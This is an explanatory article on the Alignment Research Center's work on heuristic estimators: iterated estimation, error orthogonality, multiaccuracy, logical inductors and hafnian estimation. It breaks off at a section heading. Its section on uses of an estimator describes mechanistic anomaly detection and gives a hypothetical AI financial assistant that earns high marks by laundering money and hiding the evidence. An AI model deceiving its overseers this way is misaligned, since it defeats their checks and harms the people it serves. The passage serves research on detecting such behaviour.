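# The Alignment Research Center's search for a law of iterated expectations for heuristic estimators

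## What a heuristic estimator is, and why ARC wanted one

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked what rules an algorithm should obey if it estimates mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. The paper came out in October 2024 from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Its five authors are Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Eric Neyman (the corresponding author) and Mark Xu. Lincoln was at Boston University and the others were at ARC, though Christiano did his share of the work before April 2024. According to ARC's *Research update*, posted a week after the paper, most of the research was done in 2023.

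ARC proposed that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and tried to formalize this rule in two ways. The first was hard to use and the second ran into trouble on two test problems, so the paper leaves open how to state the rule properly.

### A sum of twenty digits

A heuristic argument is formal reasoning or computation that gives evidence about a quantity without proving its value. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm $G$ (for "guesser") that takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns a best guess of $Y$ based on those arguments, written $G(Y \mid \Pi)$.

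Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sum. Take the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120, read off the sixth digit after the decimal point of each, and add up the twenty digits. Call the total $Y$. Someone who has not computed any of the roots has no reason to favour one digit over another, so a fair guess for each is the average of 0 to 9, which is 4.5, and a fair guess for the sum is 90. Now let $\pi_{101}$ be a computation showing that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876. This fixes the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ at 5 and has no bearing on the other nineteen. The estimate should move by half a point, and it should go on moving as more computations arrive:

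| Arguments supplied | Calculation | Estimate of $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| $\pi_{101}$ | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| $\pi_{101}, \pi_{102}$ | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| all twenty | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + … + 0 + 2 + 1 | 78 |

An argument can also narrow down a digit without determining it. The looser bound that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049879 leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as candidates. Their average is 6.5, so given that argument alone, the estimate of the sum should be 92.

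Among existing programs, a heuristic estimator is most like a proof checker, which reads a formal statement and a purported proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. A proof checker does not search for proofs itself. A heuristic estimator likewise works only through the arguments in $\Pi$, and its output is no more sophisticated than they are. It must return 2 for the constant 2, but it therefore need not return 4 for 2 · 2 unless an argument carries out the multiplication. Similarly, 90 is the right output for an empty set of arguments, even though anyone with a calculator could find 78 in a few minutes.

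A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, after which no further proof is needed, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a number that any later argument may change. The estimator takes a set of arguments because one person may point out a reason for a high value and another a reason for a low one, and it has to combine them.

### What the 2022 paper asked

The concept comes from an earlier ARC paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which starts from how mathematicians estimate quantities without proof. Its leading example is the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) up to some large number $N$. A random number in that range is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about $1/(\ln N)^2$,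 giving about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs.

The middle step is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation, at which point the estimate is revised. Here, if $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the estimate, but the net effect is still to raise it by about 30%. The same method gives a badly wrong estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, because one of the two is always even.

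The 2022 paper was about whether an efficient algorithm could do this sort of reasoning in general, accepting sound arguments but not spurious ones. It listed six properties that a good estimator should have, two of which matter most for what came later.

*Linearity* requires that for all numbers $a$ and $b$ and all expressions $X$ and $Y$,

$$G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi).$$

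*Respect for proofs* requires that if $\Pi$ includes a proof that $Y$ is at least 0, the estimate of $Y$ is at least 0, whatever else $\Pi$ contains. Together, the two rules ensure that quantities proved equal in $\Pi$ get equal estimates, and that an estimate stays within any bounds proved in $\Pi$.

Linearity rules out one natural method, which is to return the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the arguments allow. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint is then 1/2 for each of the four products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. Exactly one of these products equals 1, so they add up to 1, and linearity requires their estimates to do the same, but the estimates add up to 2.

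The remaining properties were that the estimate of a constant is the constant itself, that repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change the estimate, that irrelevant arguments don't change it either, and that the estimator applies the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues could state the last two only informally. They deliberately did not require every extra argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because a correct computation can move it further away. In the digit sum example, the first computation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, when the true value was 78. They knew of no estimator with all six properties and left finding one as an open problem.

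### Why linearity and respect for proofs are not enough

In chapter 9 of his Columbia University doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) showed that an efficient algorithm can satisfy the two formal rules in the restricted setting of Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logical operations that turns a string of input bits into a single output bit, and the quantity to estimate is the fraction of all possible inputs on which the output is 1. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit equals the average of the estimates for that circuit with some input bit fixed at 0 and with the same bit fixed at 1.

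Neyman's algorithm first collects every linear inequality about these fractions that the arguments prove. It adds the equations that must hold between circuits that differ only in which inputs are fixed. Then it uses linear programming, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to find numbers that meet all the constraints, and extends those numbers to circuits that don't appear in the arguments. The algorithm runs in polynomial time.

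Many different sets of numbers usually meet the constraints, and the algorithm returns whichever one the solver finds. Taking the centre of the region of permitted values would settle the choice, but uninformative constraints can then change the estimates. Neyman gives an example with three circuits about which nothing is known. The centre of the permitted region puts each fraction at 1/2, as it should. Neyman then adds a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do, along with the inequalities that relate its fraction to theirs. These inequalities hold for any three circuits, so they carry no information about these three, yet the estimate for the first circuit rises from 1/2 to 14/25.

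The reason is geometric. If the three fractions are all 0.1, the fourth can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1. If they are all 0.6, it can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The second case takes up more room in the enlarged region, so the centre shifts towards it. An estimator that changes its answer for this reason is not weighing evidence as a mathematician would understand it, but it still satisfies both rules.

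Neyman proved that adding even a simple third rule, that an estimated fraction must always lie between 0 and 1, can force the estimator to count the solutions of certain logic formulas exactly. Consider a family of formulas with $k$ clauses of three variables each, identical except for which variables are negated. On average over the family, a formula is true on $(7/8)^k$ of its inputs, and this is easy to prove. Suppose the estimator is given that proof, together with $8k$ short proofs that an input violating a given clause makes the formula false. Its estimates for the violating inputs must then average 0, and since none may be negative, each is 0. Its estimates for the other inputs may not exceed 1, so each must be exactly 1 to give the correct overall average. By linearity, the estimator then gives the exact number of solutions of every formula in the family. No polynomial-time method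 for counting these solutions is known, so an efficient estimator probably cannot obey all three rules.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

ARC looked to probability theory for a different kind of rule. Suppose someone picks a number $p$ at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and flips it out of sight. An observer who knows only this procedure should put the probability of heads at 1/2. When the observer learns $p$, their probability will change to $p$. The possible values of $p$ average 1/2, so the observer should expect their new probability to be 1/2 on average, the same as their current one. If the average were 0.6, they would have had reason to say 0.6 already.

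This is the law of iterated expectations: today's expectation of tomorrow's better-informed estimate is today's estimate. In symbols, if $\mathcal{H}'$ stands for some information and $\mathcal{H}$ for that information and more,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{H}]\;\big|\;\mathcal{H}'\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{H}'].$$

For a Bayesian reasoner, someone who revises their probabilities by the rules of probability theory, the same fact is called the martingale property. Such a reasoner can still expect to change their mind. They may even think a small rise in a probability is likely, as long as an unlikely but larger fall balances it.

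Christiano and colleagues carried the idea over to heuristic estimators, with arguments in the place of information. Their principle of unpredictable errors is the informal rule that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its simplest form it asks that

$$G\big(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)\;\big|\;\Pi\big) = 0,$$

so that, given some arguments, the estimator's guess at the error it makes with those same arguments is zero. In the digit sum, the estimate after the first computation could be anything from 85.5 (if the digit is 0) to 94.5 (if it is 9). Before that computation, the guess at the later estimate should be the average, 90.

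The analogy is not exact, because no chance is involved. The sixth decimal digit of $\sqrt{101}$ has always been 5, and the uncertainty about it comes only from arithmetic that nobody has done yet. The law of iterated expectations is a theorem about random variables, but for a heuristic estimator it is a requirement that still has to be defined precisely. It could apply to the estimator's guesses about its own later output (iterated estimation) or to its average error over a chosen collection of expressions (accuracy).

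### What ARC wanted to do with an estimator

ARC wanted a heuristic estimator to help it understand neural networks. Researchers learn most of what they know about a network by running it on inputs and looking at the outputs, but conclusions from one kind of input may not carry over to another. Rare failures are also hard to find this way, because a failure that occurs with probability $p$ takes on the order of $1/p$ samples to observe. Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead, but they mostly rely on strong assumptions about how networks represent concepts, and they seek explanations that people can follow, which may not exist for everything a large network does. Formal verification doesn't require a human to follow the reasoning, but it does require a proof, and ARC staff thought tight proofs about the interesting behaviour of large networks were out of reach.

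Jenner's *ARC paper* (2022), an outside summary of the 2022 work, placed heuristic arguments somewhere between these last two approaches. A machine could check them, so nobody would have to understand them, and they could be much shorter than proofs because they need not provide certainty. ARC has kept to this aim, writing in a later post, *Competing with sampling*, that the explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

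The 2024 paper sketches three uses. The most developed is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which tries to tell whether a network is doing well on a new input for the usual reasons. Let $M$ be a network trained on inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, and let $L(x, M(x))$ be its loss, a number that is low when it performs well. Without any arguments about how $M$ works, $G$ should treat it like a network with random weights and estimate a high loss. Suppose someone finds a set of arguments $\Pi$ that brings the estimate

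$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x, M(x))]\;\big|\;\Pi\big)$$

down to the low value that $M$ really achieves. Then $\Pi$ explains why $M$ does well in training. Now take a new input $x^*$ on which the loss is again low, and compute $G(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \mid \Pi)$. If this estimate is low too, the old explanation covers the new case. If it is high, $M$ has done well on $x^*$ for some reason that $\Pi$ leaves out, and $x^*$ is flagged as an anomaly.

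In Neyman's toy version, a circuit takes three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs 1 if the larger of $a$ and $b$ equals the larger of $b$ and $c$. This happens about a third of the time because $b$ is the largest, and very occasionally because $a$ equals $c$. A good estimator that has only the proof for the first case should return 1 whenever $b$ is the largest and something near 0 otherwise, even when $a$ equals $c$ and the circuit outputs 1. The gap between the estimate and the output then reveals the second mechanism. His more worrying example is an AI financial assistant that gets high marks in training for good trades, and later gets them by laundering money and hiding the evidence. The marks are the same in both cases, so checking outputs alone could miss the difference.

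This requires finding $\Pi$, which in general is as hard as finding proofs. ARC hoped to learn the arguments alongside $M$ by gradient descent, the same process of small repeated adjustments that trains the network.

The second use, *safe distillation*, involves a slow network that people trust and a fast one that they do not. A heuristic estimator would predict the slow network's output on a new input, using the fast network's internal computations and an argument for why the two networks agree in training. In the third use, *low probability estimation*, the estimator would estimate the probability that a network does something catastrophic but so rare that random sampling would almost never find it.

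## Two ways to say that an estimator cannot predict its errors

### Guessing its own later estimates

ARC's first way of making the principle exact stays close to the law of probability behind it. In the definition of Christiano and colleagues, a heuristic estimator has the *iterated estimation* property if, for every expression $Y$, every set of arguments $\Pi$ and every subset $\Pi'$ of $\Pi$,

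$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi)\;\big|\;\Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

The inner $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the algorithm's estimate of $Y$ given all the arguments. The outer $G$ treats this estimate as an unknown number and estimates it from the smaller set of arguments. The law of iterated expectations has the same form, but with information in place of arguments.

In the digit sum, let $\Pi'$ contain the computation for $\sqrt{101}$, and let $\Pi$ contain the computations for $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{102}$. The estimate from $\Pi'$ is 90.5, so the rule requires the guess at the estimate from $\Pi$ to be 90.5 too, even though that estimate is actually 90. An algorithm could return 90 by extracting the computation for $\sqrt{102}$ from the expression $G(Y \mid \Pi)$, but Christiano and colleagues do not want this. Combining arguments is the hard part of the problem, and they want the outer $G$ to use only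 the arguments supplied to it.

ARC's post about the paper introduced the property with the simplest formula for the principle, in which the estimator's estimate of its present error is zero. One reader objected, correctly, that with the same arguments inside and outside, this expresses only a sort of self-knowledge. By linearity, the formula is equivalent to $G(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi) = G(Y \mid \Pi)$, so it requires the estimator to estimate its own present output correctly but doesn't concern arguments it has yet to see. The reply agreed and pointed to the full definition, where the inner set of arguments can be larger.

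### Errors that follow a pattern

Even the full property does not rule out every predictable error. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a reasoner who gives a claim a probability of 1/2. The reasoner is sure that it will later learn whether the claim is true, and that it will then irrationally assign a probability of 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is 1/2, which matches the present one, yet the reasoner expects the later probability to be as wrong as possible in either case.

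The fault shows up when the error is multiplied by the later estimate. The error is the truth (1 or 0) minus the estimate. If the claim is true, the error is 1 and the estimate is 0, so their product is 0. If the claim is false, the error is −1 and the estimate is 1, so their product is −1. The average is −1/2, whereas a sensible reasoner's average would be 0.

Christiano and colleagues' other property, *error orthogonality*, requires products of this kind to have an estimate of zero. For all expressions $X$ and $Y$, and all subsets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ of $\Pi$,

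$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1)\;\big|\;\Pi_2\big) = 0.$$

The first factor is the error in the estimate of $Y$ given all the arguments in $\Pi$. The other factor is an estimate of any quantity $X$, made from arguments that $\Pi$ already includes. If the product had a positive estimate, then according to the estimator, a high value of $G(X \mid \Pi_1)$ would suggest that the estimate of $Y$ was too low. Adding some multiple of $G(X \mid \Pi_1)$ to the estimate of $Y$ would improve it, so the estimate should already include that correction.

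The model here is a stronger relative of the law of iterated expectations, which Christiano and colleagues call the projection law:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{H}]) \cdot \mathbb{E}[X \mid \mathcal{H}]\;\big|\;\mathcal{H}'\big] = 0.$$

The name comes from geometry. Random variables can be treated as vectors, with the average of $XY$ as the inner product of $X$ and $Y$. The expectation of $Y$ given some information is the perpendicular projection of $Y$ onto the space of variables that the information determines. The error is the rest of $Y$, and it is perpendicular to every variable in that space.

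Setting $X = 1$ in the projection law gives the law of iterated expectations. The same step does not quite work for estimators, because $G(1 \mid \Pi_1)$ is an expression that contains the whole estimation algorithm, and none of the rules so far lets us replace it with the number 1 inside the outer $G$ when it multiplies something else. Error orthogonality therefore implies iterated estimation only with an extra assumption that allows this replacement.

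### The digit sum again

Christiano and colleagues try error orthogonality out on the digit sum. With $Y$ and $\pi_{101}$ as before, let $X$ be the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$, which is 5. The result depends on which of the three estimates use $\pi_{101}$:

| Arguments for the estimate of $Y$ ($\Pi$) | Arguments for the estimate of $X$ ($\Pi_1$) | Arguments for the outer estimate ($\Pi_2$) | Estimated product |
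|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{101}$ | $\pi_{101}$ | $\pi_{101}$ | 0 |
| $\pi_{101}$ | $\pi_{101}$ | none | 0 |
| none | none | $\pi_{101}$ | 2.25 |
| none | $\pi_{101}$ | none | 8.25 |

When all three use the computation, the estimate of $X$ is 5. The outer and inner estimates of $Y$ are both 90.5, so the expected error is 0 and the product is 5 × 0 = 0.

If only the outer estimate lacks the computation, the digit could be any $d$ from 0 to 9. The inner estimate of $Y$ would then be $85.5 + d$, since the other nineteen digits contribute 19 × 4.5 = 85.5. This is also the best guess at $Y$ given that value of $d$, so the expected error and the product are both 0 for every $d$.

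The property does not apply to the remaining two cases, because $\Pi_1$ or $\Pi_2$ is not contained in $\Pi$. Suppose only the outer estimate uses the computation. Then the outer estimate of $Y$ is 90.5, while the inner estimates are 90 for $Y$ and 4.5 for $X$, so the product is (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. Finding an error here is not a flaw in the estimator, because the outer estimate uses evidence that the inner estimates did not.

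Now suppose only the estimate of $X$ uses the computation. The inner estimate of $Y$ stays at 90, and for a digit $d$ the expected error is $85.5 + d - 90$, or $d - 4.5$, so 90 is too low on average when the digit is high. Christiano and colleagues say only that the product is positive, but averaging $(d - 4.5) \times d$ over the ten digits gives 8.25, the variance of a random digit. Again this is not a fault in the estimator, because the estimate of $Y$ was made without the computation.

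### Why nested estimates are hard to use

Christiano and colleagues raise two objections to their own properties. One is that an algorithm could satisfy them by using a special case. Whenever it had to estimate an expression of the form $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ given a subset $\Pi'$ of the arguments in $\Pi$, it could compute $G(Y \mid \Pi')$ and return that. Iterated estimation would then hold even if the algorithm estimated everything else badly.

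They want the property to follow from the way the estimator works in general, and they compare the estimator to a proof checker. For any statement and any purported proof of it, consider the claim "if the checker accepts this proof, the statement is true". This claim always has a proof. If the checker accepts, the original proof also proves the claim. If it rejects, a record of its run shows that it rejects, so the claim holds trivially. A good checker would verify either proof without a special rule for claims about itself.

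Special-casing may conflict with the older rules, linearity and respect for proofs. By linearity, the value returned for $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ would have to fit with the estimates for every sum in which that expression appears. It would also have to respect any proof about the expression that the arguments contain. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether these two rules prevent special-casing or whether any estimator that obeys both could be patched.

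The other objection is practical. A rule is most useful in the search for an algorithm if it fixes the output on simple inputs. Linearity does this, as the example of the four products showed. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation or error orthogonality contains the code of $G$, and the code is what the search is supposed to find. Neyman's thesis discusses a third property of the same family, which lets an estimator treat an estimate it has already made as a known number and take it outside the brackets:

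$$G\big(G(X \mid \Pi') \cdot Y\;\big|\;\Pi\big) = G(X \mid \Pi') \cdot G(Y \mid \Pi).$$

It nests one $G$ inside another too, so Christiano and colleagues expect the same difficulties.

### Logical inductors

In *Logical Induction* (2016), of which their 2017 paper is a shorter version, Garrabrant and his co-authors constructed an algorithm that provably has properties much like these, although it does a different job. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a theorem prover in the background adds to a list of proved statements. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can exploit a logical inductor's prices by making unlimited gains over time while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and his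 co-authors proved that a computable algorithm can meet this condition.

They also proved what happens when a logical inductor estimates its own later estimates. Write $\mathbb{E}_n(X)$ for its expected value, on day $n$, of a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long computation. Take any sequence of such quantities $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ that a program can write down efficiently, and let $f(n)$ be a day after day $n$ (the function $f$ must itself be fairly easy to compute). Then

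$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\big),$$

where the sign means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as $n$ grows. This is iterated estimation with more thinking time in place of more arguments. A separate theorem covers the case where both expectations belong to the same day, which is the self-knowledge that ARC's reader complained about.

*Logical Induction* also has a counterpart to error orthogonality. Let $w_{f(n)}$ be a number between 0 and 1 that depends in a continuous way on the inductor's prices up to the later day. Then

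$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(X_n \cdot w_{f(n)}\big) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n) \cdot w_{f(n)}\big).$$

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the expected product of the later error and $w_{f(n)}$ is approximately zero. For example, $w_{f(n)}$ could be close to 1 when the later estimate is above 0.7 and close to 0 otherwise. The theorem then means, roughly, that conditional on the later estimate being above 0.7, the inductor's current expectation of $X$ equals its current expectation of that estimate. In the long run, this rules out a reasoner who updates in the wrong direction on every discovery.

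The theorems about a logical inductor's own future follow from a single requirement, that polynomial-time traders cannot exploit it. So a general condition can produce the self-consistency that ARC was asking for, at least in this setting. But the guarantees are also weak because they concern sequences of questions in the limit, and don't cover a particular question on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds on how fast the approximations improve are poor, and that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.

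ARC wants something other than a logical inductor mainly because an inductor learns from track records, giving more weight to methods of prediction that have done well so far. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas one by one and gradually coming to trust the ones he cannot check. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that an inductor shown the heuristic argument for twin primes would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response. It would come to rely on such arguments only after seeing them predict well. A heuristic estimator should respond to the content of an argument by deduction, the first time it receives it. Christiano and colleagues did think that theories of inductive reasoning might help set the standards for judging an estimator, since mathematicians came to trust heuristic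 arguments by seeing them work.

### Average error over a distribution

To get rid of nested estimates, Christiano and colleagues replace the outer $G$ with an ordinary average. They choose a probability distribution $D$ over expressions similar to the one of interest and examine how the errors behave across it. For the digit sum, $D$ might pick the block of twenty whole numbers at random. Whether the errors cancel out then depends only on the estimator and the distribution, not on what the estimator returns when applied to itself.

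Let $f(Y)$ be an estimator, and let $X$ be a predictor, which is an easily computed quantity that carries some information about $Y$. The estimator is *X-accurate* over $D$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - f(Y)) \cdot X\big] = 0.$$

If $X$ is the constant 1, the equation means that the estimator is right on average. An estimator is *self-accurate* if the equation holds with $f(Y)$ as the predictor, so that its errors are uncorrelated with its output. It is *multiaccurate* for a set of predictors if it is accurate for each of them.

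The word "multiaccuracy" comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes a predictor that appears unbiased on each of a given set of statistical tests. One test could be whether a risk score is too high on average for a particular group of people. In the notation above, $X$ would be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definitions with expressions like $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$. The numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ come independently from the standard normal distribution, so each averages 0 and its square averages 1. The estimator $f = 3c_2$ ignores $c_1$, so its error is $2c_1$.

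- It is 1-accurate, because $2c_1$ averages 0.
- It is self-accurate, because $2c_1 \cdot 3c_2$ averages 0 when $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent.
- It is not $c_1$-accurate, because $2c_1 \cdot c_1$ averages 2.

Adding $2c_1$ to the estimator makes it exact. ARC's post describes an $X$-accurate estimator as one that contains the right amount of $X$, and $3c_2$ has too little $c_1$.

This holds in general. Suppose someone tries to improve an estimator $f$ by adding $c$ times a predictor $X$. The average squared error becomes

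$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f - cX)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f)^2\big] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f)X\big] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[X^2\big].$$

As a function of $c$ this is a parabola, with its lowest point at

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)X]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}.$$

The numerator is zero exactly when $f$ is $X$-accurate. In that case adding a multiple of $X$ cannot improve $f$, and otherwise some multiple will. In the example the formula gives 2/1 = 2, the coefficient of the missing term $2c_1$. For self-accuracy the predictor is $f$ itself, so adding a multiple of it rescales $f$. For instance, the estimator $6c_2$ is not self-accurate, and the formula gives $c = -1/2$, which reduces it to $3c_2$. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an estimator is accurate for each of several predictors separately, no weighted sum of them can improve it.

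Accuracy with respect to one or two predictors is easy to achieve, so the definition is demanding only when the set of predictors is rich. In this example, an estimator that always returns 0 is both 1-accurate and self-accurate. Accuracy is also not transitive. If $Y$ is a standard normal variable, the estimator $Y + 1$ is accurate with respect to $Y$, and $Y$ is accurate with respect to the constant 1, but $Y + 1$ is not accurate with respect to 1 because it is always too high by 1.

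### Accuracy as a rule for merging arguments

To apply the definition to a heuristic estimator, Christiano and colleagues replace $f(Y)$ with $G(Y \mid \Pi)$. Because a computation about one fixed sum is no use for a randomly chosen one, they also redefine an argument as a program that $G$ runs on whichever $Y$ it receives. $G$ is $X$-accurate if there is a set of arguments $\Pi_X$ such that the average of $G$'s error times $X$ is zero whenever $G$ is given $\Pi_X$, whatever other arguments are added. The programs in $\Pi_X$ may take only polynomially longer to run than computing $X$ does, because otherwise they could compute $Y$ exactly.

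For $G$ to be self-accurate, the equation

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi')) \cdot G(Y \mid \Pi)\big] = 0$$

must hold whenever $\Pi'$ includes $\Pi$. The error that remains after more arguments is then uncorrelated with every estimate made from fewer. This is close to error orthogonality, with an average over $D$ in place of the outer $G$, and 1-accuracy corresponds in the same way to iterated estimation.

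Accuracy also requires $G$ to use the predictors, which the nested properties do not. As the Alignment Research Center noted in its post, iterated estimation and error orthogonality mainly keep an estimator's outputs consistent with one another. An algorithm that ignored all its arguments could be perfectly consistent. To be multiaccurate, $G$ must also merge the predictors properly, so that given the arguments for $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, it returns a single estimate that is accurate for both.

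Linear regression always produces such a merge. Given predictors $X_1, \ldots, X_m$, it finds the weighted sum $\beta_1 X_1 + \cdots + \beta_m X_m$ that has the smallest average squared error over $D$. Adding a multiple of any predictor to this sum gives another weighted sum of the same predictors, so it cannot reduce the error, and the sum is therefore multiaccurate. Rescaling the sum cannot reduce the error either, for the same reason, so the sum is also self-accurate. No other weighted sum of the predictors is multiaccurate, although estimators of a different form may be.

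The weights solve one equation for each predictor $X_i$:

$$\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}[X_i X_1] + \cdots + \beta_m\,\mathbb{E}[X_i X_m] = \mathbb{E}[X_i Y].$$

Suppose the predictors for $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$ are $X_1 = c_1 + c_2$ and $X_2 = c_2$. Used alone, $X_1$ would get a weight of 5/2 and $X_2$ a weight of 3. Adding the two estimates would count $c_2$ twice, giving it a weight of 5.5 instead of 3. The average of $X_1 X_2$, which is 1 here, measures the overlap. Including it gives the equations $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 5$ and $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 3$, so $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. The combined estimate $2X_1 + X_2$ equals $Y$ exactly.

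A heuristic estimator could merge any collection of arguments this way, using the estimate from each argument as a predictor. Christiano and colleagues prove that such an estimator would be self-accurate. But it would need the average over $D$ of the product of each pair of estimates, and computing even one of these averages can be intractable when each estimate is easy to compute.

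## Estimating a product of correlated normal variables

Christiano and colleagues tried out the accuracy property on two estimation problems to see whether an efficient algorithm could properly merge even simple arguments. One problem is to estimate the average value of a product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$, where the $Z_i$ are jointly normal random variables with mean 0. The input is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entry $\Sigma_{i,j}$ is the average of $Z_i Z_j$.

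The problem is a simplified version of a more useful one, estimating the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. Additions are easy because expectation is linear, but multiplications are harder. The presumption of independence, as Christiano and colleagues stated it in 2022, defaults to $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which is wrong whenever $X$ and $Y$ are correlated. For two mean-zero variables with covariance 0.5, the default answer is 0 and the right answer is 0.5. With $n$ variables, the correlations can combine in a huge number of ways.

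### A sum over pairings

A theorem that Leon Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer. A pairing splits the numbers 1 to $n$ into pairs, so that each number is in exactly one pair. For each pairing, multiply the covariances of its pairs, then add up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1 \cdots Z_n] = \sum_{\text{pairings } p}\;\prod_{\{i,j\} \in p} \Sigma_{i,j}.$$

For $n = 4$ there are three pairings, because 1 can go with 4, 3 or 2, and the other two numbers form the second pair. The expected product is $\Sigma_{1,4}\Sigma_{2,3} + \Sigma_{1,3}\Sigma_{2,4} + \Sigma_{1,2}\Sigma_{3,4}$. If all four variables are the same standard normal variable $Z$, every covariance is 1 and the sum is 3, which is the average of $Z^4$. For odd $n$ there are no pairings, so the expected product is 0.

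This sum is the *hafnian* of $\Sigma$. It has $(n-1)(n-3)\cdots 3 \cdot 1$ terms, which is 945 for $n = 10$ and about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ for $n = 40$. Computing the hafnian is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. Li's *Counting Perfect Matchings and Hamiltonian Cycles Faster* improved on the best earlier exact algorithm, but the running time is still exponential.

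Computing the whole sum is infeasible, so a natural heuristic argument computes part of it. For a set $S$ of pairings, let $X_S$ be the sum of the terms for the pairings in $S$. These partial sums are the predictors, and the hafnian is the quantity $Y$ to estimate.

Measuring accuracy also requires a distribution $D$ of similar problems. Christiano and colleagues draw each off-diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ independently from the standard normal distribution. They make the diagonal entries large enough for $\Sigma$ to be a valid covariance matrix. This doesn't affect $Y$, because no variable is paired with itself. From here on, "average" means the average over random matrices $\Sigma$, since Isserlis' theorem has already averaged over the $Z_i$.

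Under this distribution the terms behave very simply. Each is a product of independent variables with mean 0 and mean square 1, so it has mean 0 and mean square 1 too. Two different pairings always differ in at least one pair, and the covariance of that pair is independent of everything else in the product of the two terms, so the product averages 0. It follows that for any two sets of pairings $S$ and $T$,

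$$\mathbb{E}_D[X_S X_T] = |S \cap T|,$$

the number of pairings they share. Taking $T$ to be the set of all pairings gives $\mathbb{E}_D[X_S Y] = |S|$. A partial sum on its own is therefore self-accurate: its error consists of the terms it leaves out, and these are uncorrelated with the terms it includes.

### Adding up many terms at once

Some partial sums with exponentially many terms are quick to compute. Suppose $S$ contains the pairings that pair 1, 2, 3 and 4 among themselves, then 5, 6, 7 and 8 among themselves, and so on. Each block of four has three possible pairings, so $S$ has $3^{n/4}$ members. But the sum factorizes. If $h_1$ is the sum of the three terms for the first block, $h_2$ is the same sum for the second block, and so on, then

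$$X_S = h_1 h_2 \cdots h_{n/4}.$$

For $n = 40$ this adds up 59,049 terms with only 59 additions and multiplications.

A *pairing structure* is a recipe for sums of this kind. The simplest is a single pair $\{i,j\}$, with value $\Sigma_{i,j}$. Two structures that cover separate sets of numbers can form a product, and their values multiply. Two structures that cover the same numbers can form a union, and their values add, as long as they have no pairing in common (otherwise the sum would count some terms twice). Computing the value takes time proportional to the length of the recipe, however many pairings it describes. Counting the pairings is just as quick, because it uses the same arithmetic with each single pair given the value 1.

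### Merging two partial sums when n is 4

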